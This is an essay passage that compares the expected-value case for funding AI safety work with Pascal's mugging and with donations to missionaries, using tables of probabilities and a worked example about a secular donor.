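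People distrust this kind of reasoning in Pascal's mugging. The three assumptions have a joint probability of 10⁻¹², and the chance that they are all true and the $1 million also makes the difference is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is lower than the woman's credence in the stranger. Tarsney says that much of the case for longtermism could rest on probabilities of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, but that someone with more optimistic inputs might put the figure at 10⁻⁸ or higher. He thinks longtermism holds up if we simply maximise expected value, but is less sure otherwise.

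### AI, the stranger and the missionary

The three probabilities differ a great deal between the claims.

| | Probability of the danger | Probability that paying prevents it | Does the case need enormous stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety work | 0.38% to 10% in surveys of forecasters and AI researchers | For $1 million, estimates from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷ | Not if the probability is above about 1 in 40 million |
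| Stranger's promise | Anything, even 50% | At most 10⁻²⁰ | Yes |
| Missionary work | Disputed, but above zero | Perhaps 1 in 1,000 for one convert | Yes, hell must be far worse than death |

If the stranger offered to save only the 8 billion people now alive, his promise would be worth less than a billionth of a life in expectation, so he has to keep inventing more people to make it worth accepting. The case for an AI project with a 1 in 20 million chance of success doesn't depend on invented people, because the people it might save already exist.

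Missionary work has a surprisingly high probability of preventing the catastrophe it targets. Suppose Sampson's secular donor has a 1% credence in a religion that condemns all outsiders to hell, and thinks a $5,000 gift to missionaries has a 10% chance of converting someone who would otherwise have died outside it. By her estimates, the gift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving that person from hell. The same money could save one person from malaria, so she should prefer the missionaries if she thinks saving someone from hell is worth more than saving a thousand lives, which it presumably is if hell lasts forever.

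She therefore can't dismiss missionary work just because one person's efforts make too little difference. A $5,000 gift to AI safety matches the malaria charity if it has only a 1 in 8 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. The missionaries' chance of making a difference is far higher, because they can save people one at a time, while an AI catastrophe happens to everyone or not at all.

She has more trouble working out whether the missionaries help at all. The many-gods objection implies that her gift may do more harm than good, and she has no way to find out in this life. People who work on AI safety can also do harm by mistake, but they can at least test whether a method makes a system behave better and stop using it if it doesn't.
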